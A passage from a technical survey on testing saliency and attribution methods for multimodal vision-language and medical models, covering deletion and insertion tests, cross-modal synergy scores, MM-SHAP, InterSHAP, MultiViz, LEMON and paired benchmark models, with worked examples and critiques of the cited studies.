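where φₘ is the importance of scan type m. For a known-answer test, they trained a network on artificial scans in which the tumour on T1C always matched the diagnosis and the one on FLAIR did so 70% of the time. To check what the network had learned, they made the two scans disagree. It was right 99% of the time when T1C showed the correct tumour type and never when only FLAIR did, so they set the importance of T1C to 1 and of the others to 0.

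Guided Backpropagation had the highest average MSFI at 0.49, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.22 and Grad-CAM 0.02. These low scores mean most maps placed little of their attribution for T1C on the tumour. But MSFI doesn't count the maps of the other three scans, because their weights are zero. A map that highlighted the tumour equally on all four scans would get a perfect score, even though the network used only one of them.

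A neurosurgeon rated the explainers on two real cases and gave SmoothGrad the highest rating, 0.95 out of 1. SmoothGrad's MSFI was only 0.27 on real scans and 0.03 on artificial ones. One doctor and two cases are too few for general conclusions, but the gap is a reason to measure the model's reliance on each scan separately from a doctor's approval of the map.

### Blanking or swapping one input

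When two maps disagree, a tester can find out more by changing one modality and recomputing both the output and the map:

1. Record the logit and the image map with both inputs present.
2. Replace the text with a neutral text, keep the image, and recompute both.
3. Restore the text and do the same with a neutral image, this time following the text map.
4. Repeat with inputs swapped in from other cases.

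There are four possible outcomes. In the table, blanking the text lowers t from 0.9 to 0, while v stays at 0.8.

| Output | Image map | Example | Output, before and after | Image gradient, before and after | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | v | 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 | The text plays no part |
| Changes | Same | v + t | 1.7, 0.8 | 1, 1 | The text adds its own share |
| Nearly the same | Changes | max(v, t) | 0.9, 0.8 | 0, 1 | The image can replace the text |
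| Changes | Changes | v × t | 0.72, 0 | 0.9, 0 | The text alters the effect of the image |

Each reading needs a check, because a faulty explainer can produce the same pattern. A map of CLIP's raw attention, for instance, is the same for every caption, even if the text changes the image's effect on the logit. A map that changes while the output stays the same could come from an unstable explainer. To check, the tester can alter the highlighted region once with the text present and once with it blank, then compare the effects on the logit. If the effects differ as the maps do, the contradiction comes from the model rather than the explainer.

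A blank input is not always neutral, since an empty caption still gives CLIP a list of numbers, and the brain-scan networks probably had a default answer for blank scans. In LLaVA, deleting the question also removes the task, so the tester should keep the question and blank only the accompanying information. For its Integrated Gradients baseline, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) similarly keeps the prompt's fixed parts, replaces the user's text with padding and uses a black image. Swapping in a real image from another case avoids unnatural inputs, but the new image may contradict the text, so it is better to average over several swaps.

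Agarwal illustrates the need for such a check with an invented example in which a model reads a chest X-ray and a clinical report and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. A clinician sees no sign of pneumonia on the X-ray. The model ignored the X-ray and relied on the phrase "common cold" in the report, but separate maps highlight the lungs and several phrases in the report, which suggests that it used both. Because the example is invented, it does not show how often real models behave this way.

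If a model ignored the X-ray completely, its plain gradient with respect to the X-ray would be zero at every pixel. Software that stretches each map to its own full colour range could still produce a misleading map, because it makes tiny values look bright. The tester should therefore compare the image and text on a common scale. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* does this with each modality's share of the total absolute attribution from Integrated Gradients, but it uses only 8 integration steps, so the shares may be imprecise. Even an exact share can mislead. In the maximum example, the image receives no attribution, although it could support nearly the same answer alone.

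For the pneumonia model, the tester could keep the report and swap in X-rays from 20 healthy patients, then restore the original X-ray and delete "common cold" from the report. If the logit barely changes in the first test but falls sharply in the second, the model depends on the phrase and not on the X-ray. If it barely changes in either test but falls when the tester makes both changes together, the two inputs are redundant. The next section examines the formal criteria Agarwal proposes for multimodal explanations and the conflicting rankings of explainers.

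## Testing explanations of models that combine image and text

A deletion test relies on a model losing confidence when the evidence for its answer is removed. This can fail in a multimodal model, because the text may carry the same evidence as the image. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) give an example with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They treated a human-drawn box around the racket as a perfect saliency map and removed that part of the image. The model's confidence barely changed, so the map got a very poor deletion score.

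### Why deletion and insertion fail under redundancy

Suppose that a model gives its answer with a confidence of 1, and that either the image or the text alone is enough to produce that confidence. If the tester removes image patches but leaves the text in place, the confidence stays at 1, so every map, even a perfect one, gets a deletion area of 1, the worst possible value. Every map also gets an insertion area of 1, the best possible value, even if the map is random, because the confidence is already 1 when the image is blank. Insertion minus deletion is therefore 0 for every map. The same happens when the tester removes words and leaves the image in place.

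The flat curve still shows that the model does not need the patch when it has this text, but it can't show whether a map has found the part of the image that contains the evidence.

The racket example is less clear than the calculation, because the question does not reveal the answer. The model may tend to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows, or it may infer the racket from other things in the scene, such as a court. Blanking the whole image would help to distinguish these cases. If the confidence in "yes" stays high, the model does not need the image to answer, and if it falls, the model is probably inferring the racket from the rest of the scene.

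### Two rankings of the same explainers

Ky and colleagues tested eight explainers and a random ranking on three open vision-language models: LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) and InternVL-3.5 (2 billion). Their appendix lists an older version of InternVL, so it is unclear which one they ran. The questions came from RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, and from two multiple-choice sets, CVBench and MMStar. They chose these three sets because each was designed to exclude questions that a model can answer from the text alone.

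They ranked the nine methods by insertion minus deletion, once for removing parts of the image and once for removing words of the question. They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The correlation was −0.06 (p = 0.92). Of the 36 pairs formed by the nine methods, 17 were in the same order and 19 were not. The correlation was 0.22 on RePOPE (p = 0.48) and 0.50 on MMStar (p = 0.08).

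Ky and colleagues call this an evaluation collapse, but a test on nine methods has very little statistical power. The correlation would have to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, and the margin of error around −0.06 is roughly ±0.5, so the data are compatible with both no agreement and moderate agreement. The methods are not independent either, since the study's versions of Grad-CAM and LLaVA-CAM differ only in a smoothing step. Even clear disagreement would not prove that the tests are wrong, because an explainer can be good at finding words and bad at finding patches.

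The results for single models are better evidence of a problem. On Qwen2.5-VL, every method, including the random ranking, had an image score between −0.005 and 0.008 on every dataset, so differences between methods are mostly noise. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran image deletion on the same model but had it describe photographs, so the prompt could not supply the answer. With 30% of the pixels removed, the normalised log-likelihood of the model's response was 78 for Grad-CAM and 53 for AttnLRP, where lower is better. Image deletion can therefore separate explainers on this model when the task depends on the image. Redundancy between the image and the prompt would explain why the two results differ, but so might the way missing patches were replaced. Ky and colleagues used a heavily blurred copy of the image, in which large objects may remain recognisable.

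One of their text scores also looks faulty. Random rankings should average about zero on insertion minus deletion, for the reason given in the section on ablation tests, but on RePOPE with LLaVA-1.5 the random ranking scored −0.63. The "random" order may have been the same for every question, which would strongly affect the average if the questions are worded almost identically.

### A score for synergy

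Ky and colleagues propose to measure what the highlighted patches and words achieve together beyond what they achieve separately. Let f be the probability of the model's original answer, I and T the full image and text, and ∅ a blank input. Iₖ and Tₖ are the top-ranked share k of the patches and words. Adding these parts to blank inputs gives

ins(k) = f(Iₖ, Tₖ) − f(Iₖ, ∅) − f(∅, Tₖ) + f(∅, ∅)

and removing them from the full inputs gives

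del(k) = f(I∖Iₖ, T∖Tₖ) − f(I∖Iₖ, T) − f(I, T∖Tₖ) + f(I, T)

where I∖Iₖ is the image without its top-ranked patches. The synergy score averages both over all shares:

F = ½ × ∫₀¹ [ins(k) + del(k)] dk

If the image and text simply add their contributions, the terms cancel and the score is 0.

The score needs six runs of the model at each step and two more for the full and blank inputs. With ten steps, it took 11 seconds per question. The exact alternative is the Shapley interaction index, which averages the same kind of four-term difference over all combinations of the other parts. It took 281 seconds, even with all patches and words combined into eight groups. On 200 examples, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.92. The faster score is therefore a good substitute for the slower one, but this does not establish that either measures faithfulness.

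| Method | Average synergy score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.073 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 0.12 |
| Gradient × input | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Attention Rollout with gradients | 0.099 | 0.13 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.101 | 0.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.13 |

LLaVA-CAM and TAM were designed for vision-language models, yet they barely beat the random ranking. Ky and colleagues conclude that the attention-based methods in the last three rows are the most faithful. Using a statistical model that controls for the question, the network and the dataset, they find that every explainer is significantly better than random. This is consistent with the standard deviations, which measure variation between questions rather than the uncertainty of the averages.

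For someone with a single map, though, the spread matters more than the average. AttnLRP's average lead over a random ranking is 0.029, less than a quarter of its standard deviation. The three leading methods are within 0.003 of each other, and Attention Rollout with gradients beats AttnLRP on two of the three datasets. On MMStar with Qwen2.5-VL, it scored 0.068, the same as the random ranking.

The comparison may also be unfair to some methods. Integrated Gradients ran with only 5 steps, far fewer than its developers recommend. AttnLRP ran without a rule its developers recommend for the image layers, because the rule caused numerical errors.

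### A case in which the synergy score reverses

The following calculation is not in the paper by Ky and colleagues. Suppose an image has many patches and a question has many words, but only one patch and one word matter. Let a be 1 if the decisive patch is in the top-ranked share k and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for the decisive word.

If the model needs both parts, its output is 1 when both are visible and 0 otherwise. Then

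ins(k) = ab − 0 − 0 + 0 = ab

del(k) = (1 − a)(1 − b) − (1 − a) − (1 − b) + 1 = ab

If either part is enough, the output is 0 only when both are missing:

ins(k) = (a + b − ab) − a − b + 0 = −ab

del(k) = (1 − ab) − 1 − 1 + 1 = −ab

A perfect ranking puts both parts at the top, so ab is 1 at nearly every step. In a random ranking, each part is in the top share k with probability k, so ab averages k², and the average of k² from 0 to 1 is 1/3. When the model needs both parts, the score is therefore about 1 for a perfect ranking and 1/3 for a random one. When either part is enough, the scores are about −1 and −1/3, so the random ranking scores higher than the perfect one. In that case, an explainer that ranks the decisive parts last gets the best score, 0.

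The table compares this measure with insertion minus deletion, calculated once for the image alone and once for patches and words together.

| What the model needs | Ranking | Image alone | Synergy score | Image and text together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both parts | Random | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Both parts | Decisive parts last | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Either part | Perfect | 0 | −1 | 1 |
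| Either part | Random | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Either part | Decisive parts last | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Removing patches and words together gives the right order in both cases. It needs no extra runs, because f(Iₖ, Tₖ) and f(I∖Iₖ, T∖Tₖ) are already part of the synergy score. But the altered inputs are even stranger than usual. Also, if the text alone decides the answer, the result depends only on the ranking of the words, and the synergy score is 0 for every map.

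Ky and colleagues write that their score mitigates the problems caused by redundancy, and their appendix does not discuss negative scores. All their averages are positive, so synergy probably outweighs redundancy in these datasets. But an average can combine questions with opposite signs, and some of the individual scores may well be negative. A tester can check this from the last step of the calculation. At k = 1, both ins(k) and del(k) equal

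f(I, T) − f(∅, T) − f(I, ∅) + f(∅, ∅)

which is the interaction between the whole image and the whole text, and does not depend on the explainer. A higher synergy score counts in an explainer's favour only on questions where this value is positive.

### Agarwal's criteria for multimodal explanations

Before Ky and colleagues built their benchmark, Agarwal had proposed three criteria that any multimodal explanation should meet. The criterion of modality influence compares the effect of blanking modality m on the output with its effect on the explanation Eₘ for that modality. With x₋ₘ for the input after blanking,

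‖Eₘ(x) − Eₘ(x₋ₘ)‖ ≥ αₘ × |f(x) − f(x₋ₘ)| − βₘ

must hold for all inputs, for some constants αₘ > 0 and βₘ ≥ 0. If the prediction collapses without the image but the image map hardly changes, the map is hiding a dependency and fails.

Agarwal writes that this prevents an explainer from overstating or understating a modality's role, but the formula is only a lower bound. The pneumonia model from the previous section ignored the X-ray, so blanking the X-ray leaves its output unchanged. The right side is then −βₘ, and any map passes, including one that brightly highlights the lungs. An upper bound of the same form would reject that map. Under redundancy, however, it would also reject a map that correctly shows where the evidence is in the X-ray, because blanking the X-ray would not change the output in that case either.

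The criterion also leaves the constants αₘ and βₘ unspecified. If f is a probability, it can change by at most 1, so setting both constants to 1 makes the right side zero or negative for every input, and every explainer meets the criterion. Testers would have to fix the constants in advance to prevent this.

The criterion of synergistic faithfulness shares its name with the score by Ky and colleagues but measures something else. It applies the tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which Agarwal calls necessity, to one modality at a time and leaves the others untouched:

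|f(x) − f(x with only the highlighted parts of m)| ≤ ε_keep

|f(x) − f(x without the highlighted parts of m)| ≥ ε_remove

The necessity test has the same problem as deletion when either the patch or the word is enough for the answer. Removing the patch then changes nothing, so even a perfect map fails for any positive ε_remove. The sufficiency test passes every map, even a blank one, because the text still supplies the answer. If a model ignores the image, no image map can pass the necessity test, including a blank one, which would be correct. The criterion also does not test for synergy, because a model that adds the evidence from image and text can pass both tests without any interaction between the two.

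Unified stability, the remaining criterion, limits how much the explanation may change after a small change η to the same modality or to another one. For a change in modality m and the explanation of modality n, it requires

‖Eₙ(x with xₘ + η) − Eₙ(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖η‖

for some constant L. A map that never changes passes with L = 0. A correct map can fail. In the model max(v, t) from the previous section, with v = 0.8, raising t from 0.79 to 0.81 changes the image gradient from 1 to 0. That is 50 times the change in the text, and the ratio grows without limit as the two text values approach 0.8.

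Agarwal illustrated stability with one example. A slight change to a photograph left the model's caption the same but greatly changed an explainer's scores for concepts such as "puppy". For systematic testing, Agarwal called for artificial tasks in which the contribution of each modality is known.

### Measuring modalities and interactions directly

Some methods skip the question of which patch matters and measure how much a model relies on each modality, or on their combination. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, compute a Shapley value φ for every word and image patch and report the text's share of the total size:

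text share = Σ |φ| over words / Σ |φ| over words and patches

MM-SHAP is meant to replace measures based on accuracy, which can make an input seem redundant. Suppose a model correctly decides that a picture of a dog does not match a caption about a cat. If the tester deletes the picture, the model still correctly reports a mismatch, so the picture seems not to matter. MM-SHAP uses the model's score instead of its accuracy, and it also works when the model's answer is wrong.

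On a benchmark of captions with small errors, the average text share was 50.7% for the model CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT, and 56% to 62% for four versions of ALBEF. These estimates depend heavily on the measure used. On questions about photographs, MM-SHAP put LXMERT's text share at 51.5%, but the model's accuracy fell from 72.5% with both inputs to 31% without the image and 8% without the text, which suggests that it relies much more on text. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the accuracy figures reflect the task more than the model, because a question such as "How many?" already limits the possible answers.

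Computing exact Shapley values would require running the model on every combination of parts, so MM-SHAP samples 2p + 1 combinations for p parts. A typical caption needs about 81 runs, which took 2 to 15 seconds, depending on the model.

InterSHAP measures interaction. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, blank whole modalities and calculate what share of the model's behaviour comes from their combination. In an example from *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), a patient's risk score is 0 without any input, 0.4 with tissue slides, 0.6 with gene activity and 1.05 with both. The interaction is 1.05 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.05, and its share is 0.05 / (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.05), or 4.8%. (The glioma paper gives 2.4%, because it counts only half of the interaction.)

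On artificial data, InterSHAP gave an interaction share of 99.7% for a rule that needed both modalities and 0% for a rule that used one. For a network trained on redundant data, it gave 38.6%. Wenderoth and colleagues had no expected value for redundant data, but a rule in which either input is enough gives a similar share. Its interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 and each modality has an effect of 1 on its own, so the share is 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or 33%. InterSHAP uses absolute values, which removes the minus sign that distinguishes redundancy from synergy. The glioma paper keeps the sign and interprets negative values as redundancy.

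InterSHAP's score for a whole dataset can also miss interactions, because it averages them before taking the absolute value. If half the questions need both inputs and either input is enough for the other half, the average interaction is 0, and so is the score. The version for single examples avoids this problem. The computation InterSHAP needs rises steeply with the number of modalities but does not depend on the number of pixels or words. *MultiSHAP* (2025) applies a similar calculation to every pair of patch and word, which gives much more detail, but Ky and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because it would be too slow for current models.

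MultiViz uses gradients. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, take the gradient of the output with respect to a word and then differentiate the result with respect to every pixel:

∂²f / ∂(word) ∂(pixel)

A map of the second derivatives with respect to the word "birds" and each pixel should highlight the birds in the picture. The second derivative is zero if the word and the pixel only add their contributions. Liang and colleagues also argue that it is non-zero whenever the two interact, but this does not always hold for networks with ReLUs. For example, let v stand for the pixel and t for the word. The function ReLU(v + t − 1) is 1 when v and t are both 1 and 0 when either is missing, so it needs both inputs, but its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it is undefined.

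In a user study with only three people per condition, participants tried to predict LXMERT's answers. They were right 55.0% of the time with separate importance maps, 65.0% when they also saw cross-modal maps, and 81.7% with all the tools in MultiViz.

*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) masks random parts of all modalities at once, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. A penalty pushes the weights of unimportant parts, and of whole modalities, towards zero. The weights give a score for each part and each modality. In a chest X-ray model, the image received 68% of the weight, the clinical text 26% and vital signs 6%, averaged over 24 findings.

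LEMON took 7.5 seconds per question for CLIP, compared with 9.8 for MM-SHAP and 61.3 for DIME, an older method that separates the contributions of single modalities from their interactions. The reported difference in model calls is much larger (2,714 for LEMON and 96,030 for MM-SHAP), but the running times are the safer comparison because the call counts look wrong. For all three methods, the average count is about 1.74 times the standard deviation, which fits a running total over 200 questions rather than the number of calls per question.

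Qin and colleagues test LEMON by deleting image patches and words in the order of a single combined ranking, which avoids the flat curves produced by deleting only image patches. On CLIP, LEMON scored 1.10, compared with 1.28 for DIME and 0.76 for MM-SHAP (higher is better), with standard deviations above 2.5. Repeated runs of LEMON had a rank correlation of only 0.68.

The table shows the four methods applied to models with one decisive patch and one decisive word. For MultiViz, the three models are v × t, v + t − vt and ½v + ½t.

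| Method | What it reports | Both needed | Either enough | Each adds half | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | Text's share of attribution | 50% | 50% | 50% | About 2p + 1 model runs |
| LEMON | Text's share of the weights | 50% | 50% | 50% | 800 masked inputs in the tests above |
| InterSHAP | Share due to interaction | 100% | 33% | 0% | All combinations of modalities |
| MultiViz | Size of the second derivative at v = t = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A second gradient for each word |

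A text share of 50% can therefore result from synergy, redundancy or simple addition. To tell them apart, a tester needs the signed interaction from the whole-image and whole-text calculation above.

### Paired models with known reasoning

*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) uses the kind of artificial task that Agarwal, a co-author, had called for. Each image is a grid of coloured shapes with a question such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The researchers trained two networks of the same design. One saw grids that also had red squares elsewhere, so it had to use position to answer correctly. The other saw grids in which every red square was left of the blue circle, so it could ignore position and count all the red squares.

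They confirmed the difference without maps. The counting network was always right on its own kind of grid but right only 49% of the time on the other. On questions with two reference objects, which specified both colour and shape, its accuracy fell to 8%.

A useful explainer should let a user tell the network that used position from the one that only counted. MultiViz placed about 44% of its attribution on the relevant objects for both networks. MultiSHAP placed 61.6% there for the network that used position and 68.9% for the one that only counted, so a user who took a higher share as a sign of sound reasoning would have preferred the wrong network. MultiViz's maps for the two networks may still have differed, but the share of attribution on relevant objects could not expose the shortcut.

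Some of the other criticisms are less convincing. Belsare and colleagues argue that changing an irrelevant object can never change the answer, so any attribution to it is unfaithful. But if the question is how many red squares are to the left of the circle, moving a red square from the right to the left raises the count. A network that checks positions has to process that square even when it is on the right, so a faithful map may highlight it.

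Counting red squares requires the question to name the colour and the image to show the squares, so the counting network does combine its inputs. Yet the researchers also fault EMAP, which estimates how much of a model's behaviour an additive model cannot reproduce, for attributing about 60% of this network's predictive power to interaction. InterSHAP measures the share of behaviour that depends on having both inputs, not the number of reasoning steps, so its score need not rise with complexity, as the researchers expect it to. The score fell from 0.921 with one reference object to 0.629 with three.

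### Why closed commercial models are missing

Ky and colleagues tested only open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the other studies of maps in this section also used open models. Gradient methods require access to a network's weights and internal calculations, which companies do not provide for their commercial models. Ky and colleagues add that these models' interfaces may not reveal logits, which researchers also need to compute their score. These studies therefore provide little evidence about gradient maps for the most capable models, and outsiders cannot run the missing tests.

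Methods that only mask inputs and compare outputs work on more models, and *MultiSHAP* is meant for closed models too. If the interface returns only a text answer, the tester can estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With 100 repetitions, the standard error is up to 0.05 for each probability and up to 0.10 for an interaction calculated from four probabilities. This is precise enough to tell strong synergy from strong redundancy on one question, but not to detect differences as small as the 0.029 between AttnLRP and a random ranking.

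Vision-language models can also be asked to explain their own answers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) studies how faithful these explanations are when a modality is missing, and it includes two proprietary models. This approach needs no gradients, but it evaluates what the model writes about its reasoning and cannot check a saliency map.
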